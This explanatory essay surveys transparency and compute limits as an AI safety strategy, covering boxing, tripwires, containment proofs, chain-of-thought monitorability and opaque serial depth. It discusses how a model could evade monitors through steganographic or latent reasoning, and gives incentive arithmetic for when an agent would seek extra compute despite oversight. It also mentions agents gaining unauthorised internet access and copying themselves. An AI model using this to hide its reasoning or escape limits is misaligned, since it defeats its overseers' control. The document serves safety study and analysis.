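# Keeping Advanced AI Systems Transparent and Computationally Limited as a Safety Strategy

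## What it means to keep an AI system readable and limited

Keeping advanced AI systems transparent and computationally limited is a proposed strategy for making artificial intelligence safe. Developers would build systems whose workings people can read, and developers or governments would limit how much computation those systems use or what they can do. The reasoning is that people who can follow what a system is doing have a chance to stop it before it does harm, and that a system with few abilities can do only limited harm even when nobody is watching. Much of the early writing on the subject concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. The leading systems today are language models, and what "readable" and "limited" can mean depends a good deal on how those models work.

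### How a language model works

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its main component is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that use billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

Training begins with random weights. The developer's software runs a passage through the network, compares the prediction at each point with the actual next token, and nudges the weights to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following, and the weights come without labels, so the rules are very hard for people to read afterwards. The usual measure of how badly a model predicts is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average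 negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely options.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb for common designs, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and running takes about 2. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Producing one token then takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, one thirty-billionth of the training compute, but the model is trained once and run again for every request.

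A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to the next token, during which the model writes nothing out. The software then adds the new token to the text and runs the network again. Each pass goes through a fixed number of stages, called layers, which limits how many successive steps of calculation the model can do before it produces a token. A chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts, lets the model exceed this limit because every later pass can read what the earlier ones wrote. In the standard design, the transformer, later passes can also reuse internal results from earlier ones, but each layer can use only results from the layers below it. A calculation with more successive steps than the network has layers must therefore go through the written tokens at some point.

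Limiting how much a model can compute without writing out its steps also makes it more transparent, because it must do more of its reasoning in text that people can read.

The text a model writes on the way to an answer may not accurately record the calculation that produced the answer. After the first round of training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the reward depends only on the outcome, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs, so nothing in the procedure requires the text to be accurate.

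An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by using tools such as code, files and networks. Software around the model treats some of its output as commands, carries them out, adds the results to the model's input, and runs the model again. The same model can be a chatbot in one program and an agent in another, so much of what an agent can do depends on what its developers have connected it to.

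### What people mean by transparency

Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

A model is interpretable by design when its developers build or train it so that its internal steps correspond to things people can understand. For example, they might force the network to use very few connections, so that a person can trace each one, or make every prediction pass through a set of named concepts. This approach is attractive because the explanation and the mechanism are the same thing. However, the constraint applies throughout training and may make the model predict worse, with higher perplexity at the same compute.

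Researchers can decode a model's internals after training without changing the model or reducing its performance. They record an ordinary network's internal numbers while it processes text and look for patterns that appear together with some concept. They can then alter a pattern and see whether the output changes as they expected. But the resulting account only approximates a mechanism that nobody designed to be readable, and it may leave out the part that matters.

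Reading the chain of thought is by far the easiest approach, since it takes no special tools. Its value depends on how closely the text matches the model's actual computation, which two measures help assess. A model's no-CoT capability is how hard a task it can do without writing a chain of thought. While this stays low, a difficult and dangerous task should leave a written trace. CoT controllability is how often a model can shape its chain of thought as instructed. High controllability makes the text weaker evidence, because a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could also leave something out.

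All this is meant to secure monitorability, the general term for how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions or internals. It depends on the observer as well as the model, because even a perfectly legible record does little good if it is too long for anyone to check.

### Where a limit can go

One way to limit an AI system is to set a compute cap, a binding upper limit on the compute used to train or run a model. Some policy proposals would write such a cap into law or treaty. A cap differs from a threshold that triggers duties, such as reporting or testing, but lets the developer continue. A training cap limits a model's ability only indirectly, by restricting the compute used to train it. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. If the compute needed halves, a fixed cap allows a model that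 would earlier have needed twice the permitted amount.

Limits on the compute used to run a model are separate from limits on training compute, because a model trained under a cap can still run in thousands of copies or work on one problem for days. Limits on running a model can also conflict with transparency, depending on what they restrict. Limiting the calculation in each forward pass, with a smaller network or fewer layers, pushes more of the reasoning into the text, where an observer can read it. Limiting the number of tokens favors models that get more done per token and leaves less text to read. Anyone who proposes to restrict "inference compute" therefore needs to specify which limit they mean.

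A developer can also limit particular abilities. Capability removal means training a model without a dangerous ability, for instance by leaving the relevant material out of the training text, or removing the ability after training. In principle, this offers the best trade-off between safety and usefulness, because the model stays good at everything else.

Containment restricts a system's access to the outside world, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection. It doesn't change the model itself, and a system of any capability can be contained or given full access to the internet.

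### Oracles and confinement

Early writers studied containment more than any other kind of limit. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They reviewed various ways of controlling one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. In his follow-up, *Risks and mitigation strategies*, Armstrong attributed much of the risk to the people who read the answers, since they can be manipulated or come to depend on the machine. He still rated oracles as strictly safer than general AIs, with room for many extra precautions.

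Over the same period, Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to define the "AI confinement problem" formally and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment, which might at least delay harm from the system while people continued to benefit from it. In *The AI containment problem*, a later essay for general readers, he called long-term and secure confinement unlikely and hoped that his protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

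In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) agreed with sceptics that containment is not a long-term solution. They presented it as a tool for testing systems while researchers develop sturdier safety properties, such as value learning and corrigibility. In value learning, a system learns what people value and furthers it. A corrigible system helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. They also checked public records of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. This evidence is mainly about ordinary software, but AI containment depends on such software.

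The literature on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, does not fit present practice well. Developers give agents access to code, files and networks because it makes them useful, and such agents are close to the opposite of an oracle. The argument about oracles still matters, because if even an oracle is not clearly safe, then restricting access cannot by itself make a more connected system safe.

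### Bostrom's distinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its standard vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. Someone who hires another person to find a house cannot easily check how hard that person looked, and the two have different interests. Whoever pays for an AI project has this problem with the engineers, and the engineers have a stranger version of it with the machine they build, which Bostrom calls the control problem.

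He sees two general ways to deal with it. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it aims at. He lists four methods of capability control, several of which are recognisably early versions of current proposals.

- Boxing restricts the system's contact with the world, physically or by narrowing the flow of information. At the extreme, the machine takes typed questions and replies only "yes" or "no". Bostrom doubts that perfect isolation is possible, since any dealing with a human being compromises it.
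- Incentive methods arrange the surroundings so that cooperation pays.
- Stunting handicaps the system itself: slow hardware, less memory, or data from one narrow field only.
- Tripwires are tests and detectors that shut the project down if the system crosses some line in its behaviour, its abilities or its internal processing.

The incentive method shows that the boundary between the two categories can be blurred. In Bostrom's example, the system gets 99% of its maximum utility (the quantity it acts to maximise) from the first of a series of reward tokens, 99% of what remains from the second, and so on. Suppose that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating less than 1%. Then defection can yield at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 0.980 of the remaining utility, even if it secured all the later tokens. Cooperation yields about 0.99, so the system cooperates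 even though nobody has reduced its abilities. Danaher found the label confusing because the method seems to overlap with motivation selection. Bostrom doubted that the method would suffice, partly because a system might distrust the people who hand out the tokens and take dangerous precautions against them.

Stunting is the direct forerunner of a compute cap. Bostrom objects that too much stunting leaves just another piece of dumb software, while too little leaves a system that can overcome its handicap. Trazzi and Yampolskiy later tried to quantify where such limits should lie. Bostrom raises a related doubt about restricting data, which also applies to capability removal. A body of text that looks narrow to its compilers, such as one on peptide chemistry, may imply a good deal about other subjects, and a strong reasoner could work out some of the missing facts unaided. Both objections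 concern a superintelligence, so they don't rule out a useful middle ground for weaker systems. Experiments are needed to find out whether one exists.

Tripwires make limits depend on transparency. A tripwire on internal processing can fire only if someone can interpret that processing, and a test for dangerous abilities is informative only if the system's performance reflects what it can do.

Bostrom wanted capability control to supplement motivation selection. *Superintelligence 20*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, summarizes his view that capability control is "a short-term measure" and that people will at some point want to select the motivations of AIs. Any method has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards its advantage over humans may be too great for anyone to impose a constraint on it.

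Some readers at the time thought he exaggerated the problem. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who wanted more thought given to simply cutting the power, and the writer Kevin Kelly, who saw unwanted behaviour as an engineering problem that people would correct as it arose. Kelly added that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. That was fair then, but in 2026 several OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during cyberattacks.

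When nobody is sure of an AI system's goals, even an imperfect limit on the system can reduce the risk of catastrophe. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that lead to a failure, in which a catastrophe requires six conditions at once. Three concern capability: superintelligence is possible, somebody builds the system that leads to it, and containment fails, where "containment" means any measure that keeps the system from gaining a decisive advantage. The other three concern goals: human attempts to make the goals safe fail, the system does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. As an illustration, if containment and goal safety each failed one time in ten, independently, both would fail one time in a hundred. The paper assigns no probabilities, however, and independence is doubtful.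 A system with unsafe goals is the one most likely to work against its containment, so the two failures would tend to occur together.

*Option control* describes an ideal case in which an AI has no option that would lead to a takeover with any non-trivial probability. The AI's motivations would then not matter for avoiding a takeover, though they would still matter for other purposes, and developers would still have to get useful work out of it. The essay adds that discussion of AI alignment often assumes nobody could realistically achieve this with a superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about limits therefore comes from people having different systems in mind.

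### What a limit costs

A limit that makes an AI system safer may also make it less useful. The limit can then fail because of the people who have to work with it, regardless of what the AI does. Bostrom noted that physical containment reduces what an AI can do for its owners, and that some sponsors and developers may not tolerate this. He also expected developers to lose patience with tripwires that kept halting their work. Babcock and colleagues worried that a container might be secure but unusable, or usable only until a researcher, trying to get work done, breaks something its security depends on.

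Competition makes this worse. *Superintelligence 13* observes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a powerful system without giving anyone a way to use it safely at full capacity. The limited AI is then "overtaken by some other unconstrained AI as soon as someone else isn't so careful". On that view, using these methods is like slowing down AI research, which helps for a while but doesn't solve the problem. The post adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a limited AI might be almost as useful as an unlimited one, or useful enough to help bring about a more stable situation. A political scientist who commented on the post objected to the "we" in such discussions, because international politics has many sides with different values and incomplete information, and even within one country rival agencies keep secrets from each other.

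The worry persists in more recent writing. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists risks of restraint, including ceding ground to authoritarian regimes, provoking a backlash without any gain in safety, and building up an "overhang", a store of progress that arrives all at once in a society that has not adapted to it. It still concludes that people should try hard to be able to restrain AI development when safety requires it, and that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

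The size of these disadvantages is an empirical question. If a readable model performs nearly as well as an opaque one, competition is a minor problem. If it needs a hundred times the compute, few developers will choose it unless somebody compels all of them to. Whether the strategy deserves support therefore depends on whether developers can build readable, limited systems that are still worth using, how much performance they lose by doing so, and whether the limits hold when the system is a capable agent.

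## Theoretical arguments about what limits can guarantee

Bostrom objected that a heavily stunted machine would be useless and that a lightly stunted one could overcome its handicap. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) looked for a level of limitation between the two and based it on the human brain. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. They reasoned that people should be able to manage such a system if it had no more speed, memory or knowledge than a person.

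### Holding a machine to human limits

The estimate starts from about 100 billion neurons with some 5,000 synapses (connections) each, which makes 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Bostrom had earlier used the same count to put the brain at no more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 200 per synapse. If each synapse stores one bit, the brain stores at most about 10¹⁵ bits.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy would allow an AGI far less storage than that. They call anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia then came to about 12, and a machine with such a reference work permanently to hand would know more than any person. They would prefer a much lower figure, and cite Turing's guess that 10⁷ bits might be enough for his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation. (They write "Gb" and move between bits and bytes, so the ceiling they had in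 mind could be eight times lower.)

Several further limits copy human weaknesses. Working memory would hold two or three pointers to stored items, and built-in delays would slow how the system processes images and makes choices. The system could not rewrite its own code, either because a rule forbade it or because the developers had encrypted the code. Supervisors would see a log of which processes were running, when, and how much compute each used. The system could not erase the log or learn that anyone was watching. The log is meant to catch what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, when a system that behaved well while weak stops doing so once it is strong.

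They also list fourteen human biases that might make an AGI safer. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take, would prevent it from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual use, would keep it from hacking. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, because some people plan coups and break into computers despite having these biases.

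Language models now make it possible to check the main numbers. Ten gigabytes is 8 × 10¹⁰ bits, enough for 5 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 20 billion if the developer rounds each one to 4 bits. Google's open model Gemma 3 12B would take about 6 gigabytes at 4 bits. Models of this size run on a good laptop. They hold conversations, translate, answer questions on most school subjects and write short working programs, though they fall well short of the leading systems. A useful system can therefore fit under the ceiling, which answers half of Bostrom's objection. But the Wikipedia rationale is weaker now, because the weights of such a model already contain a rough summary of far more text than Wikipedia does.

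The ceiling of 10¹⁷ operations per second hardly restricts a model this small. A 20-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so it could produce 2.5 million tokens per second across many conversations. Memory access is a much tighter limit. An ordinary model has to read all its parameters from memory to produce one token. At the 10 gigabytes per second that Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote for a computer's working memory, a 10-gigabyte model produces about one token per second, or more in total if each reading serves several requests. They wanted memory access to be slower than a person's, but found it difficult to say how fast a person's is.

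They concede many weaknesses. A machine with human-level hardware could still be superintelligent in the quality of its thinking, because evolution did not optimise the brain's methods and a better design could do more with the same number of operations. Stating exactly what people can and cannot do would be at least as hard as passing the Turing test. A ban on self-improvement might be very difficult to enforce and might conflict with corrigibility, since a corrigible system has to accept changes. It may be impossible to build anything generally intelligent under such heavy constraints, and nobody could extend the design to a safe superintelligence. The most damaging concession is that a limit on the initial hardware "is not a real restriction" if the system can buy computing power online. The proposal assumes that other measures prevent this.

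The idea lasted longer than the particular numbers. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) treated "artificial stupidity" as one of two competing long-term approaches to AI safety.

### What the halting problem rules out

Trazzi and Yampolskiy offered estimates and said where those estimates might be wrong. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) claims to prove mathematically that no containment method can work. Its argument rests on a 1930s result by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

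No program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The usual proof assumes that such a checker exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction: it loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

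Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem to the problem of predicting harm. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always determine whether a program R, given data D about the world, will harm people. Given any program T with input I, one can build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can affect nothing, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops. Harm could therefore be used to determine whether T stops for every T and I, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. So Harm cannot exist, and neither can a controller that blocks a program exactly when it would do harm.

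To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that its program can simulate any other program (that is, it contains a universal Turing machine) and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. The proof is valid, and it shows that no single procedure can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless ones. A developer who wants to contain one system needs much less than a procedure that works for every program.

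First, the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory and time, which no real machine has. A closed machine with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states, and if it returns to an earlier state it will repeat itself forever. Running it for 2ⁿ steps therefore shows whether it ever stops. This method works in principle but is useless in practice, because for a machine with 10 gigabytes of memory, 2ⁿ has about 24 billion digits. A time limit is more practical. If software stops every program after a million steps, anyone can find out whether a program finishes within the limit by running it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a system with a cap on the compute of each run. The cap doesn't make the system safe, however, since a program can do harm before it reaches the limit.

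A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove safe and refuse all others, including many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because it applies only to checkers that are right about every program. Engineers can go further and design a program so that a desired property can be proved, combining parts that provably have the property in ways that preserve it.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They describe formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, as a fruitful field that works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They doubt that it can help with a machine that takes the whole world as its input, which they think society's hardest problems require. This practical concern is reasonable, but it does not follow from the halting problem. It also suggests a reason to restrict what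 a system takes in and what it may do, because verification works best on narrow systems.

Busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, illustrate how hard it is to predict what a program will do. With five internal states, the record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other candidates had resisted analysis, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with computer-checked proofs and confirmed the record. The general problem is undecidable, but people can still solve many instances of it, though the five-state case took decades.

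The paper appeared in a journal in 2021 and drew considerable press coverage. By then Alfonseca and colleagues had narrowed the abstract's claim from containment to "total containment". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

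Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputed a wider claim that Alfonseca and colleagues had drawn from Rice's theorem. They said the theorem makes every non-trivial property of a program undecidable. Strictly, it covers only properties of the function a program computes, not others such as whether the program finishes within a thousand steps. Fox concludes that the theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. He grants that proof may well be possible for particular systems and requirements, but calls certainty "a tremendously high bar".

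### Whether people could follow the explanation

Yampolskiy made a parallel argument about transparency in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019). He claims that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations it could give. The only completely accurate account of how a large network reached an answer is the full record of its arithmetic, and no person can follow billions of multiplications. Any account short enough to understand leaves out details that may have affected the decision.

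This claim is weaker than a theorem, since "understand" has no agreed mathematical definition, but its central point seems right. But as with the halting problem, the difficulty depends on demanding a complete solution. The claim applies only to completely accurate explanations, and only for some decisions. An overseer usually has a narrower question, such as whether the system is trying to copy itself to another computer. People answer questions like that about one another without a complete account of anybody's brain.

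Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a test along these lines, in which part of a calculation counts as interpretable to the extent that people who see only that part can correctly answer questions about what the model is doing. Researchers can then measure interpretability as a matter of degree. However, Yampolskiy's argument shows that no such score can rule out surprises, because nobody may have asked the important question.

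Arguments from unexplainability also apply less to systems that are interpretable by design. For those systems, the question becomes whether they can be capable enough.

### How bounded depth can force reasoning into text

The most useful theoretical result for this strategy is more modest and concerns how many steps a model can take in succession. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a measure called opaque serial depth. They represent a calculation as a network of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and mark every point where people can read the result, such as a written token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest network of reasonable size that computes the same thing. The size restriction excludes a table listing the answer to every question, which would be shallow but impossible to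 build.

Depth counts only the steps that have to happen one after another. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds, because the additions in each round can happen at the same time and each round halves how many numbers are left. A network can therefore do a very large amount of arithmetic at small depth.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

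depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of values the network uses to represent each token, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, 8,192 values and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer takes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps and the whole network takes 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds 100 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Counting each layer as one step is usually enough for comparing designs.

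Counting each layer as one step, a model with 100 layers takes 100 steps before it writes a token. If its developers loop the layers eight times before each token, it takes 800. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning with the ordinary design, it takes about a million steps in all, but it writes a token every 100 steps. Neither design can complete several thousand successive steps without writing a token, so the model has to use the text to solve a problem that needs that many.

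The bounds of Brown-Cohen and colleagues depend heavily on what a design passes from one step to the next. The table applies them to a 100-layer model that runs for 10,000 steps, counting each layer as one unit.

| Design | Longest stretch that nobody can read |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer with a written chain of thought | 100 |
| The same layers looped eight times per token | 800 |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | about 10,100 |
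| Latent reasoning, which feeds internal values back instead of text | 1,000,000 |
| Unreadable memory that persists between requests | no bound from the design alone |

A written token carries little information. Each Gemma 3 token comes from a vocabulary of 262,144, so it carries at most 18 bits. Inside Gemma 3 1B, the version with about a billion parameters, a token is represented by 1,152 values of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. A latent-reasoning version, which would pass on these internal values instead of written tokens, could carry about a thousand times as much information at every step, in a form that nobody designed for people to read.

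The figure for recurrent models is a worst case. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, has a mathematically equivalent version that processes tokens in parallel, so its true depth is only moderately above a transformer's. Looped models, however, can be deeper than their loop count suggests. In one published variant, the early passes for a new token can use results from the late passes for previous tokens, so the unreadable path grows with every token, however few loops each one gets. Readers can't tell whether this happens in a model if its developer reports only the number of loops, or gives a depth without saying whether it covers one token or a whole answer.

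Looping a model's layers is not necessarily alarming. The online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, about an OpenAI model that reportedly uses loops, notes that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Looping is a concern because developers can add loops much more easily than layers.

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, supports the claim that some tasks need depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow networks of reasonable size cannot solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves efficiently. Under those conjectures, one problem they cannot solve is planning a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. A shallow model should therefore struggle to do much planning in one forward pass, and planning is the kind of work an overseer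 would most like to see written out.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how much written steps add to what a transformer can do. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length *n*, a transformer can do little more than it can with none. If the steps grow in proportion to *n*, it can, under the usual conjectures and with a small change to the design, do any job that requires a fixed amount of memory and a single pass through the input, such as tracking a ball under one of several cups through a long series of swaps. If the steps grow as some power of *n*, it can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in such a number of steps. These results concern what some setting of the weights could achieve as inputs grow without limit, so they don't show which tasks a particular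 trained model can do without written steps.

A model can do dangerous things without much depth. Some harmful acts take little thought, and for others the model may have memorised a plan in training. It may also replace a long chain of steps with a shortcut, or with many guesses made in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues accept that a model with little opaque depth could still do some bad things. They hope that the acts they fear most, such as starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company that built it, require a plan that the model develops and revises over many steps.

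A model that must write out its intermediate results may still write them in a form people can't understand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in principle perform undetectable steganography, hiding a message in innocent-looking text, and they expect that deliberately training one to do so would eventually succeed. The argument from depth guarantees that intermediate results pass through the tokens, but not that people can read those tokens. Their readability depends on how models learn to write. A model that begins by imitating human text will tend to use words in their ordinary senses, and later training for results alone may weaken that tendency.

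Sheffield and colleagues therefore count text as readable only if the model first learned it by imitating material that people understand, developers have added no new symbols without human meanings, and they have not retrained the model to treat the text as some other kind of data. Reasoning that turns into gibberish over a long training run still counts as readable under this definition. They chose it so that anyone could determine a design's depth before training begins, which makes the measure easier to use when deciding what to build. However, a design can have a low score even if no one can follow its chain of thought.

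One possible check for hidden codes is to have a second model reword the reasoning at every step. If the first model still reaches the same answers, it was probably relying on the ordinary meaning of the text, because rewording would have destroyed a code. The check does little against a model that hides something only rarely. If the rewording is too infrequent, a model could also reason in code between rewordings and then state the result plainly.

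Estimates of a model's depth depend on what counts as one operation. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues, who use more permissive rules, calculate at most 1,954. Both figures are upper bounds, so the ratio between two designs measured the same way is more informative than either figure alone. A high count can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, scores high largely because each of its 61 layers performs two long rounds of normalisation (rescaling numbers so that they stay in proportion). Each round takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so no dangerous reasoning can take place there. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their own definition.

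A cap on training compute is a poor way to limit opaque depth. Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters in use. Since the most efficient model size grows about as the square root of training compute, depth should grow roughly as the eighth root of compute. Cutting training compute tenfold would therefore reduce depth by only about a quarter, and if training compute rises fivefold every year, depth would double only every three to four years. A switch to latent reasoning could multiply depth a thousandfold at once, with no increase in training compute. Keeping reasoning in the text therefore requires restricting the model's design.

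### Why an agent might want more resources

The possibility of buying compute online undermines Trazzi and Yampolskiy's proposal only if a system would try to do it. Stephen Omohundro gave the classic reason to expect this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Almost any goal is easier to reach with more compute, money or time. An agent whose goal is to prove a theorem can search further with more computers, and so can one whose goal is to cure a disease or win at chess. So an advanced agent will tend to acquire resources whatever its goal is, unless its designers counteract the tendency. Bostrom later made this argument a central part of his case for worrying about superintelligence.

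The core argument is that extra resources add to the actions an agent can take and remove none, so its best available action cannot get worse. An agent that cares only about its goal has no reason to refuse resources it can get without sacrifice or risk.

In practice, attempts to get more compute do carry a risk, and whether that risk deters an agent depends on how much the extra compute would help. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing its task with the compute it has, and a 99% chance with ten times as much. If it tries to get the extra compute, there is some probability *q* that somebody notices and shuts it down before it finishes. Trying is worthwhile only if 0.99 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 0.90, which means that *q* must be below about 9%, so even mediocre monitoring would deter this agent. Now suppose it has a harder task, with a 10% chance of success using the compute it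 has and a 60% chance with more. Trying is then worthwhile for any *q* below about 83%.

The second case poses a difficulty for a strategy of limits, because the further a limit falls short of what an agent's task requires, the more the agent stands to gain by getting around it. Developers who cap an agent's compute would be wise to give it tasks it can finish within the cap, or goals that include staying within it.

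Critics reply that the argument assumes an agent that pursues a single open-ended goal, plans far ahead and gives no weight to how it reaches the goal. An agent whose goal is to do its best within an hour on one computer gains nothing from a second computer, because using it would defeat the goal. An agent that cares only about its next few actions has little use for resources that take a week to obtain. Defenders can answer that even a modest goal gives an agent some reason to acquire more resources, since an agent that is 99% sure it has finished could use them to become surer. But the gain is at most one percentage point, so a small drawback or risk removes the incentive. The critics' reply is therefore fairly strong for limited goals, provided that the agent has the goal its developers intended.

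An agent with a reason to open an account, pay for a server and move its work there also needs the skill to do so. Lack of skill offers less protection as models improve, and least for agents whose developers have already given them code, networks and credentials. Language models also may not maximise any fixed goal. Training makes some behaviours more likely than others, and a model may have picked up a habit of respecting limits from its training text, or of getting round obstacles from a reward that depended only on results. The argument is a reason to test for resource-seeking in agents with demanding tasks and broad access, but it cannot be used to predict how often a particular model will seek resources.

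## Experiments on making a model's internals understandable

In experiments so far, the penalty for building a model to be readable has ranged from a few percentage points of accuracy to a thousandfold increase in compute. The size of the penalty depends mostly on how much of the model has to be readable.

### The supposed trade-off with accuracy

Some statistical models are easy to read. A generalised additive model, a design from 1986, learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

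prediction = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Some models make predictions by adding up a separate curve for each input, so anyone who wants to know how a patient's age affects a predicted risk can look at the curve for age. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that these models were too limited for complex language tasks. For example, the effect of the word "not" depends on the words around it, which a sum of separate curves can't represent. Such limitations led many researchers to assume that a model couldn't be both accurate and readable.

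The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019) that simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones on tables of data with meaningful columns, once somebody has prepared the data carefully. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can use more than a hundred pieces of information, but a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and number of previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately.

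Rudin also gave a general reason to expect this. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. She also distrusted explanations added to a complicated model afterwards. If a simple explanation agreed with the model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. If it disagreed in some cases, it would misdescribe the model in those cases.

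Her evidence is strongest for tables with named columns. A token has no fixed meaning, so a readable language model first needs a substitute for the columns.

### How a concept bottleneck works

In a concept bottleneck, a neural network scores the input on each of a list of named concepts. A second, much simpler function makes a prediction from those scores alone. Training needs examples labelled with both the correct answer and the concepts present, and the developer penalises the model for errors in either.

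Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It scores a review 0.9 for "good acting" and 0.7 for "dull plot", and the second function multiplies these scores by +2 and −3. The total is 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3, so the model classifies the review as negative. A person who thinks the model has misread the remark about the plot can change 0.7 to 0.1, which raises the total to 1.5 and makes the classification positive.

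The explanation of the second step is complete, because the prediction depends only on the concept scores. The first step is still an ordinary network, and nobody can tell how it computed the 0.7. A score may also carry information that its label doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. For example, a "sports" score might also encode something about the writer's gender, which the second step could then use.

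A fixed list of concepts also discards relevant information that those concepts don't capture. Later designs therefore add a side channel for everything else, which recovers accuracy but lets some information bypass the named concepts.

### What fixed human concepts cost

Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, measured the loss in performance in a case where people chose the concepts in advance. The task was to decide from an insurance company's written accounts of car accidents whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable. An insurer's staff must base such decisions on certain considerations, such as who ran a red light, and ignore others, such as nationality.

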